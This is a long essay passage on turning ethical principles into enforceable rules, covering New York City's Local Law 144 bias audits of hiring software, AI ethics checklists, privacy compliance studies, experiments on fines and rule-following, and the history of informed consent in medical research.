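The New York City Council passed Local Law 144 in 2021, and it took effect in July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to help choose whom to hire or promote must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants that it uses the tool.

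The main figure in the audit is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply for jobs through the CV software, which selects 100 of the men and 76 of the women. The selection rates are 0.50 and 0.38, so the impact ratio for women is 0.38/0.50 = 0.76. The audit must report these ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two.

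As a rule of thumb, US federal agencies treat a ratio below 0.80 as evidence that a selection method puts a group at a disadvantage. Local Law 144 sets no such limit. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.76 has done what this law requires and can keep using the software, although an applicant might sue under other anti-discrimination laws. The law was intended to use publicity to steer applicants away from employers whose tools looked biased and to encourage employers to buy fairer tools.

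Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, so it at least does not fix one conception of fairness, and anyone can read a published ratio of 0.81 and still object. But the law depends on people reading the figures, and few employers have published any.

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues sent 155 students to look for audits and notices on the websites of 391 employers, as a job applicant might. They found audit reports from 18 employers, about 5%, and notices from 13. Wright and colleagues explain that nobody can tell whether the other employers were breaking the law. Some may not have used the tools the law covers. Others may have sent the notice by email, which the law allows, or put the report where the students did not find it.

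Employers also decide whether the law covers them. Under the city's rules, a tool is covered only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those of a person. An employer that gives the CV software's score and a recruiter's opinion equal weight can therefore consider itself exempt, while a competitor that gives the same software's score the most weight must publish an audit. Applicants cannot tell which employers are covered. Wright and colleagues call this public ignorance "null compliance". They could measure how many employers had shown that they complied, but not how many had failed to comply.

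An employer with a bad result may even be safer not publishing it. The law sets penalties of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, which Wright and colleagues put at a theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year. A discrimination lawsuit can cost much more, and a published ratio of 0.76 would help the applicant who brings it. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) report in *Auditing the Audits* that 96% of the 386 impact ratios Wright's team collected were above 0.80. This may be partly because employers with lower ratios did not publish them, though vendors may also have tuned their tools to reach 0.80.

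### What a published ratio leaves out

Gerchick and colleagues collected all the audits they could find up to early November 2024, a total of 116 in 44 reports. One of the main problems was missing data, since many applicants do not state their sex or ethnic origin. In an invented case, the software selects 100 of 200 men and 84 of 200 women, a ratio of 0.84. Another 60 applicants, six of whom it selected, did not state their sex. If all 60 were women, the true ratio would be about 0.69. If they were all men, women would have a slightly higher selection rate than men. When Gerchick and colleagues allowed for the missing data, they found that the ratios for many of the tools could fall below 0.80.

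A different problem affects tools that score applicants instead of selecting them. For these, an auditor must report the share of each group that scores above the median, the middle score of everyone tested. Suppose 100 of 200 men and 100 of 200 women score above it, so the impact ratio is 1.0. If the employer interviews only the 20 applicants with the highest scores, and 17 of them are men, the impact ratio for women in getting an interview is 3/17, or about 0.18. The employer could still truthfully publish the 1.0 and comply with the law.

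The auditor also has a good deal of freedom. According to Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, the city's rules leave open how the auditor gains access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An audit may leave out data from certain periods if the omission is disclosed in the report. The law also does not require testing for bias by disability or age. Gerchick and colleagues cite research that traces this narrow focus on race and sex partly to industry lobbying.

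An employer that uses a covered tool and publishes nothing has failed to comply. This harms applicants but does not change what fairness means, and the city could address it with inspections and fines. More inspections would make no difference to the employer that publishes the 1.0 ratio, because it has complied. By the differing-answers test, the ratio has replaced the principle if the personnel department answers a complaint about the 17 men by pointing to the audit. Some journalists encouraged this reading of the audit. Gerchick and colleagues quote early news reports that the law would make companies prove their software "isn't sexist or racist", which no figure in the audit could do.

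Applicants are unlikely to correct such misunderstandings. *New Research*, a summary by Consumer Reports, one of the organisations behind the 2024 study, concludes that job seekers can't be expected to find or use the audits. Even researchers had trouble, because the city keeps no central collection. Gerchick and colleagues also noticed that employers often posted a new audit at the same web address as the old one, which erased the previous year's figures.

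The city did little to make up for this. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published an audit of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. The Comptroller judged enforcement "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate reviews of employers' compliance, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). For the same 32 companies, the city had found one problem and the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential ones, according to Langley's *NYC Local Law 144* (2026), a reference page from a company in the bias audit business. The city's reviewers may have looked for a report and stopped once they found one, much as the judges in Edelman's study did with grievance procedures, but careless checking could also explain the difference.

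*NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* (Timko and Schmidt) reports that the department promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. Adopting them should reduce the number of employers who ignore the law, but it will not change what the impact ratio measures. Writing in August, the employment lawyers Cunningham and Witt (2026) still singled out the Comptroller's audit as the notable development under Local Law 144. They also describe a different approach in Illinois. Amendments in force there since January 2026 require employers to give notice of AI use and prohibit them from using AI in a discriminatory way, a duty they cannot meet by publishing a figure.

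### Checklists and the people who fill them in

Most companies that work on AI ethics use tools that no law requires, such as checklists, toolkits and self-assessment forms. The OECD listed 703 tools for trustworthy AI in March 2024. *The rise of checkbox AI ethics* (Kijewski, Ronchi and Vayena, 2024) analysed 17 reviews of tools for AI in general or in health care to find out whether anyone had established that such tools work. Each review covered between 6 and 121 tools.

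The reviews found very little testing of the tools. One reported that none of the tools it covered came with information on how their developers had ensured validity or reliability. In another, fewer than a third directly addressed how to tell whether a company had used them successfully. Private companies had been especially active in developing the tools. Most of the tools help with designing and building a system, and few help with monitoring it once it is in use. A company can therefore complete a checklist before launch but have no comparable tool for finding out what happened to its users afterwards.

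Despite their paper's title, Kijewski and colleagues did not observe anyone ticking boxes. An untested checklist may still make a developer think of a group of users they had forgotten. *The ethico-politics of design toolkits*, which also draws on earlier reviews, makes the stronger claim that most toolkits can achieve little change because they contain a reductionist idea of ethics. That is a judgement about the toolkits' content, and how much it matters depends on how people use them.

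For *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025), McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues interviewed 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK, mostly at technology companies. Most treated fairness only as measurable bias in a model or its data, and overlooked how their own decisions about design and use might cause harm. Tests for bias were usually informal and done out of personal interest. A senior data analyst described giving company leaders several versions of a model with different trade-offs between profit and bias, and said the leaders chose mainly by profit.

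Participants expected companies to do the legal minimum. They said bonuses sometimes depended on obtaining a certificate, and some auditors discussed their findings with the company before writing anything official. The audits checked whether documents existed more than how good they were. These accounts fit Power's description well, but they come from a small group whom the researchers found through their own professional contacts. The audits were mostly about information security, and only two participants mentioned financial pressure on auditors to approve a company.

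The interviews also suggest that law is not the only thing that narrows ethics. The AI Act's high-risk requirements did not yet apply, so they cannot be the reason these professionals think of fairness as a number. A likely reason is that a number is easier to present to a manager than an argument about justice. A law that accepts the number as proof could make the habit much harder to break, because anyone who questioned it would have to explain why the company should do more than the law requires.

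### When vague duties produced serious work

Edelman's theory suggests that vague duties invite symbolic compliance, but research on privacy found that they can also encourage substantive compliance. Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan interviewed leading corporate privacy officers in the United States and later in Germany, France, Spain and the UK. In *Privacy on the Ground* (2015), they report the most serious internal practices in Germany and the United States, where the law left companies more room for interpretation. In France and Spain, which had more detailed rules, privacy staff put more of their effort into meeting formal requirements.

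The American case is especially surprising because the country had no general privacy law for companies. The Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, relied mainly on its power to act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices, an open-ended legal standard. Privacy officers told Bamberger and Mulligan that they could not predict what the agency would object to next. Following the wording of earlier cases was not enough, so they asked what customers would expect and tried to get involved while products were still being designed. New state laws also required companies to tell people when their data had leaked, which gave senior managers a reason to listen to privacy officers.

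Ari Waldman, a law professor, then asked whether this concern for privacy reached the people who build the products. For *Designing Without Privacy* (2018), Waldman interviewed engineers, other technology workers and lawyers who write privacy notices. Many of the engineers thought of privacy as giving users notice or keeping data secure, and had little contact with the privacy officers. In *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020), Waldman applied Edelman's theory and argued that impact assessments, training sessions and paper trails had begun to stand in for actual compliance with privacy law, much as grievance procedures had in employment law.

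The researchers disagree partly because they asked different people. Bamberger and Mulligan chose privacy officers whom others in the field regarded as leaders, and who had good reason to believe in their own work. Waldman heard from more junior staff, who might not have known that a privacy officer had already influenced a decision. Both descriptions could be true of the same company. The engineers may see only a form, even if the privacy officer who sent it thought hard about what customers expect.

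The regulator's behaviour probably mattered more. American employers and companies handling personal data both had vague duties. Judges increasingly accepted employers' procedures without examining them, but the Federal Trade Commission could challenge a data practice even if the company's own policy allowed it. A privacy officer who doesn't know what will satisfy the regulator has to think about the purpose of the law. Once the regulator reliably accepts a certain document, the officer can produce that document instead.

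American privacy law moved some way in that direction. In settlements announced in 2011, the Federal Trade Commission required Google and Facebook each to set up a comprehensive privacy programme and have an outside assessor review it every two years for 20 years. Other companies could see from the settlements what a satisfactory programme looked like. The legal duty was as broad as before, but companies could more easily predict what it required, which may be one reason Waldman found more symbolic compliance than Bamberger and Mulligan had a few years earlier.

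The same could happen with the CV company's file on Article 10. The company will have to keep checking whom its software rejects if the first inspectors ask to see the shortlists as well as the bias report. If they accept the report alone, lawyers will soon tell other providers that the report is enough.

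## Legalistic reading and what enforcement does to judgment

When lawyers tell a company that a bias report is enough, they are predicting what an inspector will accept. The company's developers may take this to mean that they owe rejected applicants nothing beyond the report. That would be a legalistic reading, which treats a rule's wording as the whole obligation and anything it does not forbid as allowed. Enforcement may encourage people to read rules this way, and researchers have tested parts of that argument.

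### Why enforcement might favour the wording

Suppose a city wants people rather than software to decide whether food couriers lose their work. It turns this principle into a rule that an employee of the delivery platform must confirm every suspension before it takes effect. At one platform, an employee confirms 300 suspensions an hour, or one every twelve seconds. The platform obeys the rule, but the software is really making the decisions. At another, the software freezes an account at three in the morning because someone has stolen the courier's phone. Nobody is on duty to confirm the suspension, so the platform has broken the rule, even though the courier is grateful for the freeze.

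If the city and the platforms disagree about such cases, somebody has to settle the dispute. The rule's wording is the easiest thing to agree on, because everyone can see that it covers "every suspension" and does not mention thinking, whereas they may never agree on how much thought a suspension deserves. The platforms expect a judge to go by the wording, so they design their procedures around it. Eventually their staff stop asking what the confirmation was meant to achieve.

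It is hard to deny that an authority must be able to settle disputes, since it could not enforce anything otherwise. The rest of the argument consists of claims about how people think, any of which could be wrong.

### Agreeing on the wording

Good experimental evidence supports the claim that people agree more easily on a rule's wording than on its purpose. In *Coordination and expertise foster legal textualism*, Hannikainen and colleagues (2022) asked people in 15 countries which acts violated a rule. Their studies had 5,794 participants, including those in a separate game. People tended to follow the letter of the rule rather than its spirit, so they would probably say that the platform with the fast clicker had complied and the one that froze the stolen account had not. This tendency was much stronger in some countries than in others because people differed in how much their moral view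 of an act affected their judgement.

In the game, two players who could not communicate had an incentive to give the same answer, which made them keep closer to the literal meaning. Each had to guess what the other would say, and the wording was the one thing they could be sure they shared.

The survey participants already tended to favour the letter of the rule when nobody was rewarding them for agreeing, so enforcement can at most strengthen that tendency. Unlike the players, companies can also communicate. If the city published guidance that a confirmation counts only when the employee has opened the courier's file, the platforms could all follow that reading, which is closer to the rule's purpose than the bare wording is. The Commission's guidelines on manipulation could do the same for the AI Act.

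Hannikainen and colleagues also found that legal experts set aside their moral view of an act more than laypeople did, and so judged more literally. This matters because developers usually learn about a law from lawyers. (The comparison cannot separate the effect of legal training from the possibility that literal-minded people are more likely to study law.)

There is less evidence on whether people adopt the reading they expect from a judge. The game comes closest to testing this, since each player had to anticipate someone else's interpretation. But even if people do adopt that reading, they will read literally only if they expect the judge to. *Standard Textualism*, a review of every divided decision on the meaning of statutes in the US Supreme Court's 2020 to 2022 terms, finds that the court's focus on text often produces narrow rulings that depend on the facts of the case. A company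 that expects such rulings cannot safely treat the text as a checklist. The EU's Court of Justice, which has final authority over how the AI Act is interpreted, considers a provision's context and objectives as well as its wording, so a European platform that anticipates its rulings has a reason to ask what the confirmation is for.

Few companies get that far. Most will deal only with an inspector. American privacy officers thought hard about the purpose of the rules mainly while they could not predict what the regulator would accept.

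### Following an instruction without looking

The last part of the argument is that people stop considering purpose when they reason. *Norms as obligations* (Hoeft, Kurschilgen and Mill, 2025) tested something close to this with 784 Americans recruited online in 2017. Each participant chose between option A, which paid them 60 cents, and option B, which paid them 50. The choice also affected a partner, and chance determined whether the partner would get 10 cents from A and 50 from B, or the reverse. Participants could find out which before choosing, for free in one version and for one cent in the other.

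Some participants also saw a request from the experimenters to choose A, and others a request to choose B. The request gave no reason and carried no penalty, and the screen reminded people that they were free to ignore it. Without a request, 32% looked up what would happen to their partner. With one, 25% did, whichever option was requested, so people were not just using the request as an excuse to keep the extra ten cents. Among those who had looked and knew that B would leave both players worse off, people asked to choose B were 18 percentage points more likely to do so than those who saw no request.

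The employee with twelve seconds per courier may be in a similar position, because the rule calls for confirmation but nothing prompts the employee to find out what a suspension would do to the courier. But the drop from 32% to 25% is modest and only just statistically significant (p = 0.04), and the researchers had not registered their hypotheses in advance. The experiment also tested authority rather than enforcement, since nobody faced a penalty, so a voluntary code from a respected employer might have the same effect.

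It can be reasonable to follow a rule without looking further. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz, whose theory the experiment tested, held that a legitimate authority has already weighed the reasons for and against an act, so people who obey need not weigh them again. Someone who rethought every rule at work would be slow and often wrong. Following rules this way does harm in cases the rule-makers did not foresee, such as the stolen phone.

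### When a penalty changes the question

Enforcing a rule adds penalties, which may weaken people's moral motives for following it. Economists and psychologists call this crowding out. For example, a platform manager might think of a wrongful suspension as an injustice to the courier. Once the city sets a €20 fine for each wrongful suspension, the manager could start comparing the fine with the cost of a proper review.

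In *Sanctioning systems, decision frames, and cooperation* (1999), Tenbrunsel and Messick report three studies of dilemmas in which each person is tempted not to cooperate, although everyone would gain if all did. In the first two, people cooperated less under weak sanctions than under none. The second study suggested that this was because sanctions led people to see a business decision where they would otherwise have seen an ethical one. A later paper by Weber, Kopelman and Messick, *A Conceptual Review of Decision Making in Social Dilemmas*, sets out a theory that fits this result, in which people ask themselves what a person like them does in a situation like this. A small penalty can change how they see the situation, and therefore how they answer.

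The best-known field evidence comes from *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), which counted how often parents were late to collect their children from ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, over 20 weeks. From the fifth week, six randomly chosen centres charged parents 10 shekels per child for a delay of ten minutes or more. The fine was worth less than $3, and a month of care cost about $380. The centres dropped the fine after the sixteenth week. The averages below come from the weekly counts in the paper.

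| Late collections per centre per week | Six centres with a fine | Four centres without |
|---|---|---|
| Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| First four weeks of the fine (5–8) | 12.3 | 9.1 |
| Last four weeks of the fine (13–16) | 19.5 | 9.5 |
| After the fine (17–20) | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Parents may have felt bad about keeping a teacher waiting until the fine let them think of the extra time as a service they could buy. On this explanation, the fine changed what being late meant to them, and the change outlasted the fine. But Gneezy and Rustichini give another explanation that doesn't involve moral feelings. The contract did not mention lateness, so parents may have feared that a centre would eventually expel their child. They learned from the small fine that nothing worse was likely to happen, and they still knew this after the centres dropped the fine. The economists concluded that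 their data could not rule out either explanation.

After the experiment attracted some scrutiny, Gneezy and Rustichini repeated it in ten centres for *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (2005), with changes suggested by the economist Ariel Rubinstein, including having Rubinstein call the managers to ask about the study. Lateness again rose in the centres with a fine, and this time it rose further after the fine ended. The increase was largest among families that had often been late before, so the fine seems to have mostly affected parents who already found it convenient to be late.

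Online surveys have produced the opposite result. People who imagined being a parent at a day-care centre said they would be late less often if there was a fine, and returned to their earlier answers when it was removed. They may have predicted their own behaviour poorly, but the result is a reason not to treat the Haifa finding as a general law.

A laboratory study helps to explain why the findings conflict. *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab* (Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup, 2019) describes an experiment in which participants received money in advance for a task. Anyone who failed to do it kept the money but left a partner with extra work. Depending on the group, they then owed the partner nothing, a small payment or a payment in proportion to the extra work. Average performance was the same in all three groups, but the payments affected people differently. When failing meant owing a payment,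 people who generally cared about others did the task less reliably, and more selfish people did it more reliably.

When the payment went to the experimenter instead of the partner, the people who cared about others became more reliable. They could no longer think of it as compensation for letting the partner down. Fines under the AI Act resemble the payment to the experimenter, because they go to the state and not to the people a system has harmed.

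Larger penalties can also deter the conduct they punish. Bar-Ilan and Sacerdote (2001), in *The Response to Fines and Probability of Detection*, found that drivers ran far fewer red lights when the fine or the chance of being caught went up. Drivers with convictions for violence or theft responded as strongly as everyone else. Drivers in the study already knew that running a red light was an offence, whereas the parents had treated lateness as a matter of courtesy before the fine.

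The philosopher Mark Migotti argues in *Paying a Price, Facing a Fine, Counting the Cost* that penalties are not prices, even though both attach a cost to an act. If he is right, a parent who pays the fine and feels entitled to be late has misunderstood what the fine is. The people who write a rule can still cause that misunderstanding, for example by setting the fine so low that it looks like a charge.

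### Specific rules and unenforced codes

Besides adding penalties, codification usually makes a norm more specific. *The effect of specific and general rules on ethical decisions* (Mulder, Jordan and Rink, 2015) found in five studies that specific rules led to ethical decisions more often than general ones, because they made it harder for people to justify an exception to themselves. The studies ruled out fear of punishment as an explanation. A developer who wants to use couriers' sick days to predict who will quit can probably reconcile this with "treat couriers fairly", but not with "do not use health data".

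Specific rules, however, had no effect on conduct they did not mention, while the effect of a general rule depended less on what people were deciding. Adding a general rule to a specific one brought no further benefit. Mulder and colleagues suggest that people may interpret the general rule in light of the specific one. A developer who reads "Treat couriers fairly. Do not use health data" might conclude that fairness is about health data.

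This is probably the strongest experimental evidence that a rule can narrow a principle even without a penalty. It also suggests that Parliament's abandoned Article 4a might have done little to widen the AI Act's detailed requirements, even if it had lacked the clause that let providers satisfy the general principles by meeting those requirements.

Enforcement can crowd out a motive only if that motive exists, so turning voluntary principles into rules risks less if the principles have little influence on developers. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body, on 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. Participants imagined that they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half read that the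 company's culture rested on the ACM code and saw a short version of it, while the rest read only that the company had strong ethical standards. They then chose what to do in 11 situations, many based on dilemmas posted in an online forum for programmers.

The code made no statistically significant difference in any of the 11 situations. In one, the developer could copy data to a personal drive to keep working at home. About 84% of the professionals in both groups said they would stay late at the office instead.

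The experiment had so few participants that it could have missed a modest effect, and it measured only what people said they would do. The comparison group had also read that ethics mattered at the company, so the results suggest only that the code added nothing noticeable to a general appeal. A news story may have had more influence. None of the 19 students who connected one situation with Volkswagen's cheating in emissions tests said they would write the test-evading software, and students who did not mention the scandal were more willing to write it. But students who follow such news may differ from the others in other ways.

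McNamara and colleagues adapted a 1998 experiment by Cleek and Leonard on business students, which had also found no significant effect. No replication with developers seems to have been published since. Research in other fields is more favourable. Of the eight earlier studies of simulated decisions that McNamara and colleagues cite, six found fewer unethical decisions when a code was present. Part of the problem may be that the ACM code is too general. *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025), a survey of 217 software practitioners, cites research showing that such codes often give developers little they can act on, which is consistent with Mulder and colleagues' findings on general rules.

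### What a law can teach

A law can also influence people by showing them what their society values or expects, apart from any fear of punishment. Legal scholars call this the expressive function of law. If this effect is strong, making a principle enforceable could lead people to take it more seriously.

Some of the best evidence comes from Switzerland, where some cantons charged a token fine for not voting. Patricia Funk's 2007 study, which Hoeft and colleagues discuss, found that turnout fell after cantons abolished the duty to vote, although the fine had been too small to scare anyone into voting. This is almost the reverse of the day-care result. Most likely, most citizens already thought of voting as a duty and took the fine as official confirmation. The day-care parents were under no such legal duty, and the note on the bulletin board did not describe lateness as wrong.

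Hoeft and colleagues also cite research by Lane and others showing that laws can change social norms, especially laws that set a threshold for behaviour. This effect has a drawback for a principle such as fairness, because people might learn from a numerical limit that any gap below it is fair, rather than that discrimination is serious.

Who makes the rule also seems to matter. In *When Rules Really Make a Difference*, Mulder and Nelissen report three studies in which rules requiring cooperation gave people a personal moral norm only when a self-sacrificing leader introduced them. Rules from a self-interested leader needed near-perfect monitoring to work. If this carries over to AI, developers may take a rule less seriously when they believe a rival steered it towards its own product. One expert on the European standards committee said companies could steer rules this way.

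Surveys and interviews with people who work on AI are consistent with an expressive effect. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of these practitioners. Those in Europe were consistently more aware of ethical issues in AI, and often attributed this to EU data protection law. Privacy, the principle with the most developed law behind it, came first in all four studies that compared how practitioners ranked different principles. In interviews for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), people who do ethics work inside AI companies agreed that further regulation would make executives take ethics seriously, especially if it came with fines.

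Being aware of a principle is weak evidence of understanding it, though, since someone can be aware of privacy and still reduce it to a notice, as many of Waldman's engineers did. The studies Deng and colleagues reviewed also contain warnings that documentation could become a compliance exercise. In finance, healthcare and other regulated fields, organisations often formally required fairness testing but rarely assigned anyone with the expertise to do it.

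### From parents and students to AI companies

The findings probably don't all apply equally well to companies, because the experiments studied individuals making small decisions alone. A company that sells hiring software has lawyers, competitors and shareholders, and the people who would feel guilty about a biased product may not be the ones who decide whether to fix it.

The preference for wording is probably at least as strong in companies. Developers, managers, auditors and customers all have to act on the same reading, and that reading often comes from lawyers, who tend to read more literally than other people. If the law is vague, companies will look for a more precise text. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), a study of AI ethics teams in companies, predicts that overly vague regulation will lead companies to defer to industry standards. A company may then follow the letter of a technical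 standard and hardly look at the law.

Crowding out is harder to apply to companies. A parent could weigh 10 shekels against half an hour, but a company facing a fine of millions, bad publicity and the loss of a product has much more reason to comply. A law that looks strict can still have a weak penalty if inspectors rarely find violations. New York's law on hiring software has small fines and poor enforcement, so it is closer to the conditions in which Tenbrunsel and Messick saw cooperation fall.

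The effect of enforcement also depends largely on people's existing motives. Leaders who choose between models mainly by profit, like those in the interviews by McCormack and colleagues, already treat fairness as a business decision. A fine gives them a reason they did not have before, as the payments did for selfish participants in the laboratory. Developers who test for bias because they personally care about it could lose that moral motive. If a compliance department takes over the tests and limits them to what the law lists, the company may test more regularly but stop finding problems nobody thought to list.

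No published experiment seems to have tested any of this on AI developers. Of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, 106 used interviews and only two were controlled experiments. A direct test would not be hard to design. Researchers could show developers the same sentence about human oversight, telling some that it is company policy and others that it is law with a fine attached, and then ask both groups whether the employee who confirms 300 suspensions an hour is exercising oversight.

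## Informed consent and the codes of medicine

An experiment of that kind could show how developers first react to a new law, but not how they will understand it thirty years later. Medical research has a record that long. Since 1947, judges, officials and doctors have written one principle, respect for research subjects, into texts with increasing legal force. Researchers have since measured some of the results.

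### Ten conditions from a criminal trial

In December 1946, an American court in Nuremberg began trying 23 Germans, 20 of them doctors, for experiments that had tortured and killed concentration camp prisoners. The defence argued that the rules on human experiments had been unclear. In *Reassessing the Influence of the Nuremberg Code on American Medical Ethics*, Moreno (1997) thinks this argument made a deep impression on the three judges. In August 1947 they found 15 defendants guilty of atrocities and set out ten conditions for experiments on human beings, now called the Nuremberg Code.

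The first condition of the Nuremberg Code makes voluntary consent "absolutely essential". The subject must be free to refuse, and must know enough about the experiment's purpose, methods and dangers to make "an understanding and enlightened decision". Everyone who initiates, directs or takes part in the experiment has a personal duty to determine "the quality of the consent". The Code does not mention a form, a signature or a committee.

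The judges took much of the Nuremberg Code's wording from Andrew Ivy, a physiologist whom the American Medical Association (AMA) had sent to advise the prosecution. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, which President Clinton set up in 1994 to investigate Cold War experiments, describes his testimony in *The American Expert, the American Medical Association, and the Nuremburg Medical Trial*. Ivy testified that doctors across the civilised world followed the same principles, but he admitted under cross-examination that no printed version had existed in America before December 1946, when the AMA approved three short requirements because of the trial. The AMA published them in small type among the minutes of a meeting, where few of its 126,835 members are likely to have noticed them.

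A former colleague told the inquiry that Ivy's rules mostly expressed a "personal philosophy about research". The Code therefore presented a demanding version of the principle to a profession that had never agreed on one, rather than narrowing a shared principle.

The Code also had a gap concerning research on patients. ACHRE's *Nuremburg and Research with Patients* points out that none of the defendants were accused of exploiting patients, so the court never had to consider experiments on sick people who trust their doctor. German guidelines of 1931 had required consent for such experiments too. Ivy brought up the guidelines twice in court, but the prosecutor did not pursue the subject.

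### A secret policy at the Pentagon

Most American doctors thought the Code had nothing to do with them. Moreno quotes the physician Jay Katz's summary of their attitude: "a good code for barbarians but an unnecessary code for ordinary physicians". The Code had more influence on military planners.

From 1949, some officials wanted to expose volunteers to radiation to find out how much the crew of a planned nuclear-powered aircraft could tolerate. Others objected, one of them because the United States had so recently put Germans on trial for the same thing. While the military leadership forbade such experiments, the Air Force looked for people the ban did not cover. From 1951 it paid for tests, though not for the radiation itself, on cancer patients in Houston who were receiving radiation as treatment. The Department of Defense's *Report on Search for Human Radiation Experiment Records* (1997)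 quotes the Air Force's explanation, which gives the ban as a reason for studying patients. The court at Nuremberg had left the same gap for research on patients.

In October 1952 Stephen Jackson, a Pentagon lawyer, advised that the military would have to adopt all ten conditions of the Nuremberg Code because they "already had international juridical sanction". The Secretary of Defense, Charles Wilson, made them policy for research on atomic, biological and chemical warfare on 26 February 1953. His memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Use of Human Volunteers in Experimental Research* (1953), was stricter than the Code. It required subjects to sign their consent in front of a witness, excluded prisoners of war and required the head of the Army, Navy or Air Force to approve each experiment in writing. It also dropped an exception that might have allowed deadly experiments if the doctors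 took part as subjects.

The memorandum was Top Secret, and Wilson addressed it only to the heads of the three services. When an official asked the next day to copy it for five committees that dealt with such research, Wilson's office refused. Some Army researchers had learned of the policy by May, but in 1954 the Army's Surgeon General described it as a "non-mandatory guide" for contractors. The Department of Defense later found no record that the Navy had passed the policy on below its Secretary, although the Navy already had its own rule requiring voluntary participation.

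The policy did not protect James Stanley, an Army sergeant who volunteered to test protective clothing in 1958 and was secretly given LSD. He sued, and in 1987 the Supreme Court held that soldiers cannot sue the government for injuries connected with their service. Four dissenting justices cited the Nuremberg Code, according to ACHRE. The Pentagon had kept every word of the principle and added to it, but the people it was meant to protect could not read the policy until 1975 and had no way to enforce it.

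Moreno blames the weak effect on how lawyers and administrators imposed conditions that medical researchers considered irrelevant or unrealistic. From early on, written consent protected institutions as well as subjects. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of nuclear research, asked for it in November 1947, after learning that wartime doctors had injected hospital patients with plutonium. Moreno found that the agency was worried about lawsuits and bad publicity.

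### Beecher's objection

In 1961, administrators at Harvard Medical School noticed a new clause in their Army research contracts that essentially repeated the Nuremberg Code. Joseph Gardella, an assistant dean, argued that the Code was a response to Nazi atrocities and "not necessarily pertinent to or adequate for" American research. He also doubted that sick people could understand complex information.

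Henry Beecher, a Harvard professor of anaesthesia, also opposed the clause and agreed to draft a statement of Harvard's own principles. These relied less on consent than on the relationship between patient and doctor. The Army eventually allowed Harvard to use them in place of the Code.

Beecher took research ethics seriously. According to Harvard Magazine, he had written to a Navy colleague in 1952 that he was "much concerned about some moral problems" in human experimentation. In a talk in March 1965, he criticised the Code's "naive assumption" that researchers could easily obtain consent. He argued that consent mattered, but that truly informed consent was so hard to get that many researchers had probably stopped taking the requirement seriously and often ignored it. In 1966 he published an article in the *New England Journal of Medicine* describing unethical experiments he had found in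 medical journals. Moreno counts the article among the most influential events in modern medical ethics.

Later research has supported Beecher's view of consent, but his article weakens the case for his preferred safeguard, the conscientious doctor. The doctors who ran the experiments it described also had relationships with their patients, and they had reported their work openly in journals whose editors saw nothing wrong with it. Relying on conscientious doctors would still require someone to determine which doctors were conscientious.

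The World Medical Association, an international federation of doctors' organisations, adopted its own code, the Declaration of Helsinki, in 1964. The representatives of medical research who wrote it took a more flexible view of consent where an experiment might benefit the patient. An American research society had gone further in 1959, when one of its committees recommended accepting consent that was "either explicit or reasonably presumed". Doctors can presume that a patient agrees without telling the patient anything, so this wording would have kept the word "consent" but removed most of its content. A profession can therefore dilute a principle in a voluntary code too.

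### From personal duty to committee

In February 1966, the US Public Health Service, which funded much of the country's medical research, decided to pay for research on people only if a committee at the researcher's institution had reviewed the plan. *Surgeon General's Directives on Human Experimentation* (Stewart, 1966) required the committee to judge the subjects' rights and welfare, the methods of obtaining informed consent, and the risks and potential benefits. Members could have no vested interest in the project. The institution had to keep records of the committee's decisions and "documentary evidence" of consent.

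The policy left the ethical judgement open, and a clarification in December 1966 stressed that committees must consider every project individually. But in July 1966 the Surgeon General, William Stewart, had already simplified the paperwork by replacing detailed assurances for each grant application with one general assurance per institution. He attached a model text with a blank for the institution's name. By January 1967, applicants no longer had to mention the assurance. These changes saved universities pointless repetition, but the government learned less about how each committee reached its decisions.

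The December text also covered surveys and psychological tests. It allowed for the possibility that some of these would not need the subject's fully informed consent, or even the subject's knowledge. It required "full and specific documentation" in such cases, so a study could have complete records without fully informed consent.

### What voluntary ethics had allowed

Serious abuses occurred in medical research when there were no enforceable rules on consent. From 1932, government doctors in Tuskegee, Alabama, observed several hundred Black men with syphilis and left the disease untreated, even after penicillin had become the standard cure. The men did not know they were in a study. Hackett and Hayre (2020), in *Handbook of Ethnography in Healthcare Research*, report that the men were told only that they were being treated for "bad blood". In other experiments, doctors fed radioactive cereal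 to teenagers in an institution and irradiated the testicles of prisoners.

The profession did little to punish such conduct. In 1963 the cancer researcher Chester Southam injected live cancer cells into elderly patients at the Jewish Chronic Disease Hospital in Brooklyn without telling them what the cells were. New York's authorities held a disciplinary hearing, but in 1967 Southam's colleagues elected him vice president of the American Association for Cancer Research, and he became its president the next year, as ACHRE notes.

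The Tuskegee study also shows that a written policy was not enough. In 1967 the Public Health Service extended requirements like those of 1966 to its own research, including Tuskegee, yet the study continued for five more years. It ended after the journalist Jean Heller publicly reported it in July 1972. Committees at the time could approve or refuse a plan, but nobody outside the service checked whether it followed its own policy.

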